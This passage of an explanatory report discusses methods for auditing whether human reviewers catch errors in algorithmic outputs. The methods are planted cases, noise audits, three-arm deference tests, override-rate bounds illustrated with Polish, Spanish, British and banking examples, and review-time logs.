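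All of these trials tested professionals outside their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on human oversight in general for relying on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, or on theory alone. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions while they scan a patient.

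### Planted cases in everyday work

Some workplaces outside airports plant test cases during normal operations. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, sends its analysts mock cases that look like ordinary police submissions. Separate staff communicate with the police, which makes it harder for analysts to tell where a case came from. Companies that pay people to label data for machine learning mix in items whose answers they already know and drop workers who get too many wrong. Labelling items are short and cheap, so a company can collect hundreds of results per worker, whereas a mock criminal case needs convincing physical evidence and paperwork.

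Neither practice necessarily involves an automated output, so good results, like good airport scores, would not show that people can resist a wrong one. To use the method to test people who review algorithms, an organisation has to plant a wrong output as well as the case.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes doing this for people who check software written by AI systems. It recommends measuring two catch rates on planted faults, one when reviewers work unaided and one over time in their normal role. Comparing them would serve the same purpose as the two readings by Taib and colleagues. If a reviewer finds 80 percent of faults alone and 50 percent with the machine's verdict on screen, more training in finding faults is unlikely to be the best remedy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no results from reviewers, and *Beyond accuracy* leaves tests of actual reviewer decisions to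 further work. Langer and colleagues edited the report of a Dagstuhl seminar where researchers planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that an audit can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. A reviewer may catch these and still miss a new kind, even an obvious one. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 percent of the radiologists did not notice it. As at airports, planting errors could make this problem worse by teaching reviewers to look mainly for the planted kinds.

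Re-examining random samples of decided cases turns up errors that nobody was looking for, which the audit team can then add to the collection. Some uncertainty will remain, but the office can state how large it is. If 15 percent of the errors in such samples belong to types that the audit did not cover, and officials catch 58 percent of the rest, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 49 to 64 percent.

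Reviewers may also recognise planted cases, as airport screeners sometimes notice badly projected weapons. An office can test for this by showing officials 50 planted and 50 ordinary cases in random order and asking them to say which are which. Someone who is guessing will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a score of 75 would mean the planted cases need more work. Officials who take this test should not see the same cases again in the audit. Retiring each case after a few uses also limits what colleagues can tell one another.

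At ten minutes a case, reviewing 100 planted errors and 200 planted correct outputs takes 50 hours, on top of the time needed to prepare them. For the team of 20, that is two and a half hours each. Comparing every individual reliably would take about 670 hours, since 200 planted errors per person come to 4,000 cases. Most offices therefore have time to assess a team but not to rank its members, and an office that reviews only a few hundred outputs a year may do better to re-examine all of them.

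Deceiving staff raises a different problem because employees cannot easily withdraw from a test at work, and a low score might affect their pay or job. The radiologists who worked with an imaginary AI were volunteers in an experiment. Much of the deception is unnecessary, though. Managers can announce that the office plants cases, explain why and how it will use the results, and keep secret only which cases are planted. Afterwards, they can show each official their own results and let them dispute the expected answers, which will sometimes be wrong.

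Announcing planted errors probably makes officials more careful, which is a reason to keep planting them at a low, steady rate instead of running a single audit. Some officials may also start to override outputs whenever they suspect a planted error, which would harm claimants whose decisions were correct. A rising rate of false overrides on planted correct outputs would reveal this.

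## Giving the same case to several reviewers

Planted cases need a known right answer, which an office doesn't always have. Without one, the office can give the same case to several reviewers, have them work independently, and measure how much their answers differ. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularized this test in the 2021 book *Noise*. They call it a noise audit, where noise means unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. An earlier article, also called *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), compares the test to looking at a shooting target with the bull's-eye erased. The viewer can see that the shots are scattered, but can't tell how accurate they were.

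### Noise audits in insurance and finance

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's description of the cases, which were realistic, routine requests from financial firms for cover against fraud. About 50 specialists who did this work every day read a case and put a dollar value on it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* dates the study to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48. The researchers compared underwriters in pairs, dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two.

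According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between reviewers of the same case was 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for the claims adjusters who set payouts. Two premiums that average $10,000 and differ by 55 percent would be $7,250 and $12,750, so the customer's price depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent.

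The 2016 article reports average differences of 48 and 60 percent at two financial services organisations, one of which may be the same insurer. Executives there had expected 5 to 10 percent. Managers wrote the cases, and employees spent about half a day on two to four of them. They all did so on the same day, so that they could not tell each other about the exercise beforehand, and did not know that the study concerned reliability. Professionals with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as the rest, at 46 and 62 percent.

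### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The total spread does not show why reviewers differ, but an office can divide it into parts. An error is the difference between an answer and the right one. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The two terms simply add up because deviations from an average always sum to zero, which removes the term that would combine them. Noise divides in the same way:

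noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some reviewers are generally stricter than others. For example, if three officials each decide how many hours of home care a month three people need, one official might give all three people fewer hours than the other officials do. Pattern noise arises because reviewers differ over which cases deserve more and which less. The officials might give the same number of hours on average but disagree about who needs the most.

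| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Official's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official J | 44 | 34 | 54 | 44 |
| Official K | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Official L | 46 | 66 | 56 | 56 |
| Case average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

J's average is 6 hours below the overall average and L's is 6 above it, so level noise² is (36 + 0 + 36)/3, or 24. If the officials differed only in strictness, J would have given 44 hours in Case 2, 6 below that case's average of 50. J gave 34, the lowest of J's three awards, while L gave Case 2 the highest of L's three. Six of the nine awards are 10 hours away from what strictness alone would produce and the other three match it exactly, so pattern noise² is 600/9, or 66.7. The two add up to 90.7, and the noise is the square root of that, about 9.5 hours.

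None of this required knowing the right answers. If a panel later established that they were 35, 45 and 55 hours, the officials would have a bias of 5 hours and a mean squared error of 25 + 90.7, or 115.7. Telling L to be stricter and J to be more generous would remove at most 24 of that. Most of the error comes from the officials disagreeing about what makes a person need care, so clearer criteria would be a better remedy.

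Part of the pattern noise is occasion noise, the variation in the same person's answers from one occasion to another. An office can measure it only by giving people the same case again after they have forgotten it. The square of occasion noise is half the average squared difference between the two answers, because both answers contain occasion noise. If the officials' answers typically moved by 6 hours, the square of occasion noise would be half of 6², or 18, which is a little over a quarter of the square of the pattern noise. Occasion noise can be large. Kahneman and colleagues cite research in which pathologists' two ratings of the same biopsy results had a correlation of only 0.61.

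### Agreement when overrides are rare

For yes-or-no decisions, the share of cases on which two reviewers agree is misleading when overrides are rare. If two reviewers each override 4 percent of outputs at random, both accept 0.96 × 0.96 of them and both override 0.04 × 0.04, so they agree on 92.3 percent of cases without reading any.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce given how often each reviewer overrides:

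kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 outputs and each overrides 40, but only 20 outputs are overridden by both. They disagree on 40 outputs and agree on 96 percent. With these override rates, they would agree on about 92.3 percent by chance, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. Kappa can be higher even when agreement is lower if the two answers are about equally common. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, a junior surgeon matched an expert consensus on 78 percent of 50 yes-or-no classifications, which gave a kappa of 0.55.

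Kappa is unstable when there are few overrides. If the two reviewers had checked only 100 outputs, with four overrides each and two in common, kappa would again be 0.48. One more shared override would raise it to 0.74, and one fewer would lower it to 0.22. An office should therefore report the number of shared overrides alongside kappa.

### When agreement comes from deference

Noise audits have a weakness when people review an algorithm's outputs. If every reviewer accepts all of them, the reviewers' decisions are identical, so the noise is zero and kappa calculated on the decisions to pay or refuse is 1, the best possible score.

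Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, point out that advice "trivially" makes people more consistent if it steers them successfully. They asked 643 lay people to estimate the prices of 30 New York flats and then review their estimates. People who only reread their own estimates changed 29 percent of them, while those who saw a model's estimate during the review changed 67 percent. In the group that saw the model's estimates, disagreement between people fell by about $122,000 on average, and answers moved about $105,000 closer to the true prices. Consistency and accuracy both rose because the advice was usually good. If the model had been badly wrong about a flat, people who followed it as readily would have agreed more closely on a wrong price.

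An audit therefore has to compare judgments of the same cases in three conditions, or arms: with the output hidden, with a correct output shown, and with a wrong output shown. It could run as follows:

1. The audit team takes closed cases with established answers and prepares one correct and one wrong output for each.
2. It randomly divides the reviewers into three groups and the cases into three sets.
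3. Each group judges one set in each arm, and the sets rotate between groups. Every reviewer then sees each case only once, and every case appears in all three arms.
4. For each arm, the team calculates the share of right decisions and the share of pairs of reviewers who made the same decision.

Judgments from the hidden arm take the place of first judgments. The results below are for three hypothetical offices deciding yes-or-no cases. If a share q of decisions is right and all cases are equally hard, two reviewers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)².

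| | Output hidden | Correct output shown | Wrong output shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office P | 70% right, 58% agreement | 94% right, 89% agreement | 14% right, 76% agreement |
| Office Q | 70% right, 58% agreement | 88% right, 79% agreement | 66% right, 55% agreement |
| Office R | 70% right, 58% agreement | 70% right, 58% agreement | 70% right, 58% agreement |

Office P's figures are what we would expect if reviewers copied the output four times out of five and used their own judgment otherwise. They agree with each other more often when they see an output, whether it is right or wrong, and when it is wrong, most of them make the wrong decision. Office Q's reviewers benefit from correct outputs and do almost as well with wrong ones as with none, which is what oversight should achieve. Office R's reviewers ignore the output, so they are independent of the algorithm, but a claimant's result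 depends a great deal on which reviewer handles the case.

Without the third arm, P would look like the best office. If the algorithm were wrong in 5 percent of cases, P would make the right decision 90 percent of the time and Q 87 percent. But P's reviewers would stop only 14 percent of the algorithm's errors, compared with 66 percent for Q.

If about half the decisions are right when the output is wrong, agreement falls to about 50 percent. The team should then check whether some reviewers always follow the output while others rarely do. If reviewers agree on wrong decisions even when the output is hidden, the cause is a shared misunderstanding, perhaps of a rule, rather than deference.

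With 30 reviewers, 30 cases and ten minutes a case, the audit takes 150 hours and gives 300 decisions in each arm. Reviewers may become suspicious because half the outputs they see are wrong, so the team should add unscored cases with correct outputs. Each reviewer should also get the same mix of cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to recommendations when more of their cases include one. If real reviewers behave this way, an uneven mix would make some look more deferential than others.

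The arm that shows reviewers a wrong output should use only closed cases, as should planted errors. Lee, Alvero and colleagues studied live cases in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using two equally accurate models that often disagreed. At a selective American university, they randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models put over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This method doesn't require knowing the right decision, but it can't distinguish officers who weigh the score sensibly from officers who ignore it.

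### What studies of consistency have found

Many studies in medicine compare agreement between clinicians with and without AI. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists grade 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. With AI, the average weighted kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between distant grades. Accuracy in recognising invasive cancer also rose, from 90 to 93 percent.

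The pathologists disagreed with the system on 32 percent of slides, so they were not simply copying it. But on six slides, the AI missed a cancer and pathologists using it missed the cancer too, 19 times in all. Four of these six cancers had been correctly diagnosed by at least one pathologist without AI. A three-arm audit would look for these cases, which the higher kappa does not reveal.

In other studies, the effect of AI on agreement between reviewers varied widely. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61, and the less experienced readers became more accurate. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* used a different measure of agreement, Kendall's tau-b, which rose from 0.26 to 0.72 while reading time fell from 40 to 23 seconds an image. Faster and more uniform reading could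 mean that the software pointed people to the right features, or that they looked less closely for themselves. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, kappa among six radiologists was 0.58 without AI and 0.57 with it. Each radiologist gave nearly the same scores both times, so the AI had hardly influenced them.

Evidence on caseworkers is weaker because they rarely judge the same cases. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) studied Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. They compared 11 call screeners before and after the county introduced a risk score, adjusting for differences between the children. Variation between the screeners did not change significantly, but with so few people, the evaluation could have missed a real change. Consistency was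 one of the 2019 evaluation's four stated goals, but it is not among the goals of their follow-up, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023).

A technical fault at the hotline also created an accidental version of the wrong-output arm. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) describes how the fault miscalculated some of the scores shown to staff. Green noted that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, so they resembled Office Q more than Office P.

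*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted decision rules to individual judges' records and tested the rules on their colleagues' decisions. Rules that explained the decisions of one judge, Judge 16, failed for two others. This suggests inconsistency between the judges, but they decided different cases, and unrecorded differences between those cases could contribute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that algorithmic risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, so any effect on consistency between judges was probably modest too.

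### Legitimate discretion

One objection to noise audits is that some of the variation they count is legitimate. Lawmakers give officials and judges discretion because rules can't foresee every situation, and reasonable people weigh the same facts differently. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accept that in some settings this variation is essential, because it reflects people's knowledge, experience and moral views.

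In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman says noise means only variability "where you don't want it". Diversity of opinion is often desirable, but courts and insurers are supposed to be consistent. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Discretion allows a judge to treat different defendants differently, but differences in sentences are harder to justify when only the judge changes, as in a noise audit.

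This reply is convincing for a difference of 3.5 years but does not settle how much variation an office should accept. Before the audit, a panel could set a range of defensible answers for each case, such as 40 to 50 hours of care, and the office could count only answers outside it. Some differences are also useful, because two reviewers who notice different things will catch more errors between them than two who think alike, provided both see the case.

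## Override rates in the records of working systems

Unlike first judgments, planted cases and noise audits, override rates take almost no staff time to collect, because most software that handles cases already records whether the reviewer accepted or changed each output. The rate alone does not show which outputs were wrong, but combined with an estimate of how often the algorithm errs, it can show that a review is failing.

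### What an override rate can prove

Let e be the algorithm error rate, H the catch rate and F the false override rate. Reviewers' overrides of wrong outputs make up eH of all outputs, and their overrides of correct ones make up (1 − e)F. The override rate r is the sum of the two:

r = eH + (1 − e)F

The second term cannot be negative, so eH cannot be larger than r, and therefore

H ≤ r / e

If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1 percent of all outputs, they catch at most 20 percent of the errors (0.01/0.05). They catch less than that if they override any correct outputs. The share of all decisions that are uncaught errors is at least the error rate minus the override rate, which is 4 percent in this example, or 400 in every 10,000.

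The estimate of e must not depend on the reviewers' decisions. To get one, an office can have a panel re-examine a random sample of outputs, regardless of what the reviewers did with them. Suppose the panel finds 20 wrong outputs in 400. The estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 3.3 to 7.6 percent. The low end is the cautious choice because it gives the reviewers the most credit, and even then they would catch at most 30 percent of errors.

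A higher override rate does not prove that reviewers caught the errors. If reviewers override 10 percent of outputs and 5 percent are wrong, r/e is 2, but the reviewers may have caught every error or none. Reviewers A and B had the same override rate in the 10,000 cases, yet A caught ten times as many errors.

An office that also knows F can solve the equation for the catch rate:

H = [r − (1 − e)F] / e

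A catch rate calculated from the override rate is very sensitive to F, the share of correct outputs that reviewers override. With an override rate of 4 percent and an error rate of 5 percent, the catch rate is 61 percent if F is 1 percent, 42 percent if F is 2 percent and 23 percent if F is 3 percent. Each extra percentage point of F lowers the catch rate by 19 points, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. Even a test with 200 planted correct outputs may only place F between about 0.5 and 5 percent, so the catch rate could be anything from 0 to about 70 percent. Planting errors and counting the ones reviewers catch is therefore a better way to estimate the catch rate.

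Splitting the cases by type can lower the upper limit on the catch rate without any planted cases. Suppose 500 of an office's 10,000 outputs were wrong and reviewers overrode 400 outputs, so they caught at most 80 percent of the errors. If 200 of the errors were in 1,000 handwritten claims, and reviewers overrode only 30 of those claims, they caught at most 15 percent of the handwritten errors. Even if they caught all 300 errors in the typed claims, they caught at most 330 of the 500 errors overall, or 66 percent.

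### Why a rate is low, high or falling

A low override rate can have several explanations besides a good model or a careless reviewer, the two that people tend to assume when nobody has measured the error rate. Each of the others can be tested with further data.

| Explanation | Effect on the override rate | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate, or an update has improved it | Low or falling; high if the model is poor | Error rates in random samples of outputs from before and after the update |
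| The cases are easy, or have become easier | Low or falling; high if they are hard | Override rates within each type of case and each band of model confidence |
| Reviewers have learned which outputs to leave alone | Falling | Planted cases: the false override rate falls and the catch rate holds |
| Reviewers have become complacent | Low or falling | Planted errors: the catch rate falls |
| Overriding takes extra work (friction) | Low, or a sudden drop after a new form or rule | Rates before and after the change, and in offices with different rules |
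| Reviewers fear blame | Low if managers question overrides; high if accepting an error would be worse for the reviewer | Rates by manager and by direction of the change; private first judgments compared with official decisions |
| Reviewers distrust the model | High | Rates by reviewer; the false override rate on planted correct outputs |

A change in the mix of cases can change the override rate even if reviewers' behaviour stays the same. Suppose reviewers override 2 percent of simple claims and 10 percent of complex ones. If half the claims are simple, the overall rate is 6 percent. If three-quarters are simple, it falls to 4 percent. An auditor who saw only the overall rate might suspect complacency, but separate rates for simple and complex claims would show that reviewers were acting as before.

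Splitting the override rate by model confidence is useful because most models err more often when their confidence is low. Reviewers who override 12 percent of low-confidence outputs and 1 percent of high-confidence ones are probably responding to something related to error. But if the screen displays the confidence score, they may simply be deferring to the score as well as the output. An office could hide the score in a random half of cases and check whether the difference in override rates remains.

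Comparing reviewers works best when the software assigns cases at random, since otherwise a low override rate may reflect an easy caseload. If colleagues override 4 percent of outputs and one official overrides none of 200, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 3,500. The official might be deferring to the software, or might require very strong evidence before overriding it. Planting a few errors among the official's cases would help distinguish the two.

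Fear of blame is harder to detect, because reviewers have a reason to hide it. According to the EDPS, reviewers may decline to override a system because they worry about the consequences if it proves right. Comparing reviewers' first judgments, hidden from managers, with the decisions managers can see would give some evidence of this fear.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

In many systems an official can accept an output with one click but has to give reasons to reject it. For example, the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual*, in California, requires a supervisor to approve a change to the risk score of a person on probation, select a description from a menu, write a note with the supporting factors, and alter the score by hand.

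Signal detection theory helps to work out what this does to the rate. Let q be the probability that an output is wrong, given what the official has seen, and let k be the cost to her of the extra work, in the same units as the harms w (an escaped error) and v (a spoiled correct output). Accepting has an expected cost of qw. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − q)v + k. She will therefore override only if

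q > (v + k) / (v + w)

If both harms equal 1 and overriding takes no extra work, she overrides whenever an error is more likely than not. If she counts the extra work as a harm of 0.6, she overrides only when an error is more than 80 percent likely.

For an official with Reviewer A's sensitivity and an algorithm that errs in 5 percent of cases, the best policy without the extra work is to override 1.7 percent of outputs, which catches 23 percent of errors. With the extra work, she would override about 0.4 percent and catch about 7 percent. Her ability to recognise errors is the same in both cases, so training would be the wrong remedy. The limit r/e still correctly shows that most errors escape, whatever the cause, and a discouraged reviewer protects the people affected no better than an inattentive one.

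Managers have a reasonable case for requiring officials to explain overrides in writing. The requirement deters officials from overriding on a hunch, and their reasons show what they think the model is missing. Removing it would lose that information, while requiring reasons for every acceptance as well would greatly increase the writing. As a compromise, the software could pick, say, one case in ten before the official decides and require a short reason for either answer, so that accepting saves no effort in those cases. Officials might still use stock phrases, so someone would have to read a sample of the reasons.

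### Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom

Critics of the Polish profiling of jobseekers usually cite an override rate of 0.58 percent. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who have reported a partner. Officers kept its result in 95 percent of cases, according to an external audit that the Eticas Foundation published in 2022. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they had departed from its result in 3.2 percent of cases. Commentators have treated all three figures as signs that officials simply follow the software.

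Whether that follows depends on the error rate. The table gives the highest catch rate possible at each override rate, for four assumed error rates.

| Assumed error rate | Poland (0.58% overridden) | RisCanvi (3.2%) | VioGén (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | No limit | No limit |
| 5% | 12% | 64% | No limit |
| 10% | 6% | 32% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 16% | 25% |

The Polish figure is the most damaging. For officials to have caught even half of the wrong profiles, the algorithm could have misclassified no more than 1.16 percent of people, which is hard to believe. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, argue that the tool's data about jobseekers were unreliable, that its designers misapplied a psychometric model, and that they fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. These faults suggest a high error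 rate, but they don't show how high. Appeals might have helped to estimate it, but jobseekers had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. In *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2016), Poland's human rights commissioner (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich) applied for a ruling that the law was unconstitutional, objecting that there was no adequate way to challenge a profile.

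The Polish check therefore seems to have failed, but the low override rate doesn't show that officials trusted the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of local job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. These are the views of offices, not individual advisers, but they make it less likely that staff accepted more than 99 percent of profiles because they trusted them. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, which is a likelier explanation. The stakes were high for the 33 percent of jobseekers whom HIIG counts in the third profile, which, according to AlgorithmWatch, reduced people's chances of getting help.

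The Spanish figures support weaker conclusions. Officers using VioGén could raise the risk level but not lower it, so the 5 percent of levels they changed should be compared with the share that were too low. If that share was 5 percent or less, the officers could have corrected every one. If it was 20 percent, at least three-quarters of the women whose risk the system underrated kept a level that was too low. The catch rate for levels that were too high was zero because of this rule, however carefully the officers read the file.

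RisCanvi makes predictions, so the limit on how many errors overrides could correct depends on what counts as an error. If an output is wrong whenever the prediction turns out false, the error rate might well be 20 percent or more, and an override rate of 3.2 percent would leave at least 84 percent of errors uncorrected. But even a careful official could not foresee many of those errors from a prisoner's file. If an output is wrong only when the evidence at the time did not support it, the error rate could be 3 percent, and the same override rate would be compatible with excellent review.

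Staff supply much of the information that goes into such tools, so they can also disagree with a tool by changing what they enter. An adviser or psychologist who expects an unsuitable result can answer a question differently to get another result. The record would then show an acceptance, so the override rate would understate how often staff used their own judgment.

The British model for benefit advances is newer, and its design makes agreement easier to interpret. DWP's count of about 7,000 refusals can't be converted into an override rate without the number of high-risk requests that officials paid. But DWP also compared the flagged requests with a random sample. The model scored 2.9, which means, in effect, that officials who didn't know which requests were flagged refused them 2.9 times as often as the random ones. An official who refused requests without reading them would have refused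 both kinds equally often, so the difference suggests that officials responded to something in the files. The difference doesn't show that the refused requests were fraudulent, because officials and the model may share a mistaken idea of what fraud looks like.

### Whether overrides improve results

The outcomes of overrides provide information that the override rate does not. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) tracked these outcomes in *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red, and managers could hire against its advice.

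Hoffman and his co-authors counted one exception for every pair in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one from the same pool, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Simply counting yellow hires would have been unfair to managers who had few green applicants to choose from. For example, if a manager with three green and three yellow applicants hires one of each, she has passed over two greens for one yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is one-third.

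Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the hiring test more often hired people who left the job sooner. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they knew something useful about an applicant, more overrides should have led to better hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. An auditor who treated frequent overrides as a sign of active oversight would have given higher ratings to the managers whose hires left sooner.

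The result is an average, so some managers may still have made good exceptions. Employers also care about more than how long a worker stays. And the managers were choosing colleagues, so personal preferences may have influenced them more than they would influence a benefits official.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* reports a similar result for American probation. It examined 259,571 people under federal supervision after a conviction, whose probation officers could override the supervision level that a risk questionnaire suggested. Its subtitle summarises the finding as "Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction". Outcomes are harder to interpret here than in hiring because the override can change them. If an officer moves someone to a higher risk level, closer supervision may prevent a new offence, making the officer's correct judgment look like a mistake. Separating the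 accuracy of the judgment from the effect of the supervision requires causal methods.

### Override tracking in banks

Banks have followed up overrides for decades. A lender that uses a credit score sets a cut-off, approves most applicants above it and declines most below it, and loan officers may depart from the score in either direction. In OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, distinguished overrides by their reasons:

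- Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has set for certain applications.
- Informational overrides use facts that the score leaves out, such as a large deposit at the bank.
- Intuitive overrides rest on a "gut feeling".

Policy overrides require no judgment from the loan officer, so a bank that counts them in its override rate will overstate how much its staff scrutinise the score.

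The OCC also recommended separate rates for the two directions. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declined, and the low-side rate is the share of applicants below it whom the bank approved. Suppose 8,000 applicants score above the cut-off and 2,000 below, and officers decline 240 of those above and approve 200 of those below. The overall override rate is 4.4 percent, but the high-side rate is 3 percent and the low-side rate is 10 percent. Officers override refusals at more than three times the rate at which they override approvals, which the overall rate does not show.

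Some banks sent applicants with scores near the cut-off, for instance from 190 to 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override count. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using the upper score, 210, as the cut-off for override analysis. Otherwise a bank could lower its measured override rate just by widening the range of scores it sent to an analyst.

Low-side overrides are easy to follow up because the bank has made the loans. If the score predicts that 15 percent of the 200 borrowers will default and only 9 percent do, the difference is larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, so the loan officers probably knew something that the score left out. But if the bank loses money on any group with a default rate above 6 percent, it should still have declined these applicants as a group. With high-side overrides, the bank has no loans to follow. *Model Management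 Best Practices*, from FICO, which sells credit scores, suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of them to see how those borrowers perform.

Overrides can also introduce discrimination. OCC examiners compared applicants a bank had approved by override with applicants from protected groups with similar scores whom it had refused. A catch rate calculated over all applicants would not reveal this problem.

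The best-known American guidance on the subject, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7 and also published by OCC (2011), calls for banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turn out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision". Supervisors were using overrides mainly to test the model, but the same finding also reflects well on the reviewers, who have been correcting a faulty system. The guidance gives no comparable warning about a low rate, which could come from an accurate model or from loan officers who have stopped checking.

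Under European requirements, according to Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should also regularly compare a rating model's performance before and after overrides, and act if overrides have significantly reduced its predictive power. Comparing the model alone with the model plus its reviewers measures what the reviewers contribute.

On 17 April 2026, American supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new guidance does not mention overrides. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew the 1997 bulletin, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. FDIC (2024) had instructed examiners to expect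 banks to review the performance of overrides.

Banks can still track overrides, and the new guidance continues to recommend comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. But a bank that makes only that comparison will learn how good the model is and nothing about its loan officers. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a language model that drafts a credit assessment for a loan officer to check.

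## Review times and interaction logs

An override rate doesn't show how reviewers reached their decisions. The software that records overrides can usually also record when the reviewer opened the case, which documents they looked at and how long they took. These logs cover every case and cost little to collect. They can sometimes show that a reviewer could not have formed a judgment, though they seldom confirm that the reviewer did form one.

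### What software can log

| Log entry | What it can rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reading material that takes longer than the time recorded | The clock runs while the reviewer is away, and misses work done elsewhere |
| Files opened | Reliance on a document the reviewer never opened | Opening a document is not reading it |
| Order of access | A view of the case formed before seeing the score, if the score came first | A reviewer can open the file first and still wait for the score |
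| Scrolling | Reading text that never appeared on the screen | People can scroll past text without reading it |
| Batch approvals | Separate consideration of each case, if nobody opened the cases one by one | Reviewers may study cases singly and submit them together |
| Reasons entered | Very little | Reviewers can paste stock phrases |
| Time of day | Nothing by itself | Harder cases may arrive at certain hours |

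Of these entries, the order in which an official opens the file and the score is the closest substitute for a recorded first judgment. An official who reads a file for four minutes and then opens the score has had a chance to form her own view. If the score appears as soon as she opens the case, she can still assess the file, but not independently of the score.

An office can test whether it matters if officials see the score before the main documents. Its software can hide the score in a random half of cases until the official has opened those documents. The office can then compare override rates between the two halves, as it would for first judgments.

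### When a review is too short

Suppose an official has to read a 1,000-word file before accepting an output. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult, this takes four minutes. An official who accepts the output after ten seconds would have had to read 6,000 words a minute to finish the file, so she cannot have based her acceptance on reading it.

Experienced officials skim and know where to look, so an office should base its minimum review time on a fast reading speed. At 1,000 words a minute, a 1,000-word file takes one minute. An approval after ten seconds is far below that minimum, while one after two minutes is quick but above it.

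A review time can be too short for an official to have read the case, but a longer time does not show that they read it. An official who keeps a case open for four minutes may have been reading it or answering email. In the experiment by He and colleagues, some participants did not read the questions even when they were forced to wait 30 seconds.

Even a very short time has innocent explanations:

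- One field may decide the case. If a benefit excludes anyone with savings above £16,000 and the first page shows £40,000, ten seconds is enough to confirm a refusal. It would not be enough to confirm a payment, because a payment requires the claimant to meet every condition.
- The official may have done the work earlier or elsewhere, for example by reading the file the day before or discussing the case with a colleague. The office should add up all the sessions in which she opened the case and include logs from other databases.
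- She may have studied fifty cases one at a time and then approved them with one click. The relevant times are those she spent on each case before the click.

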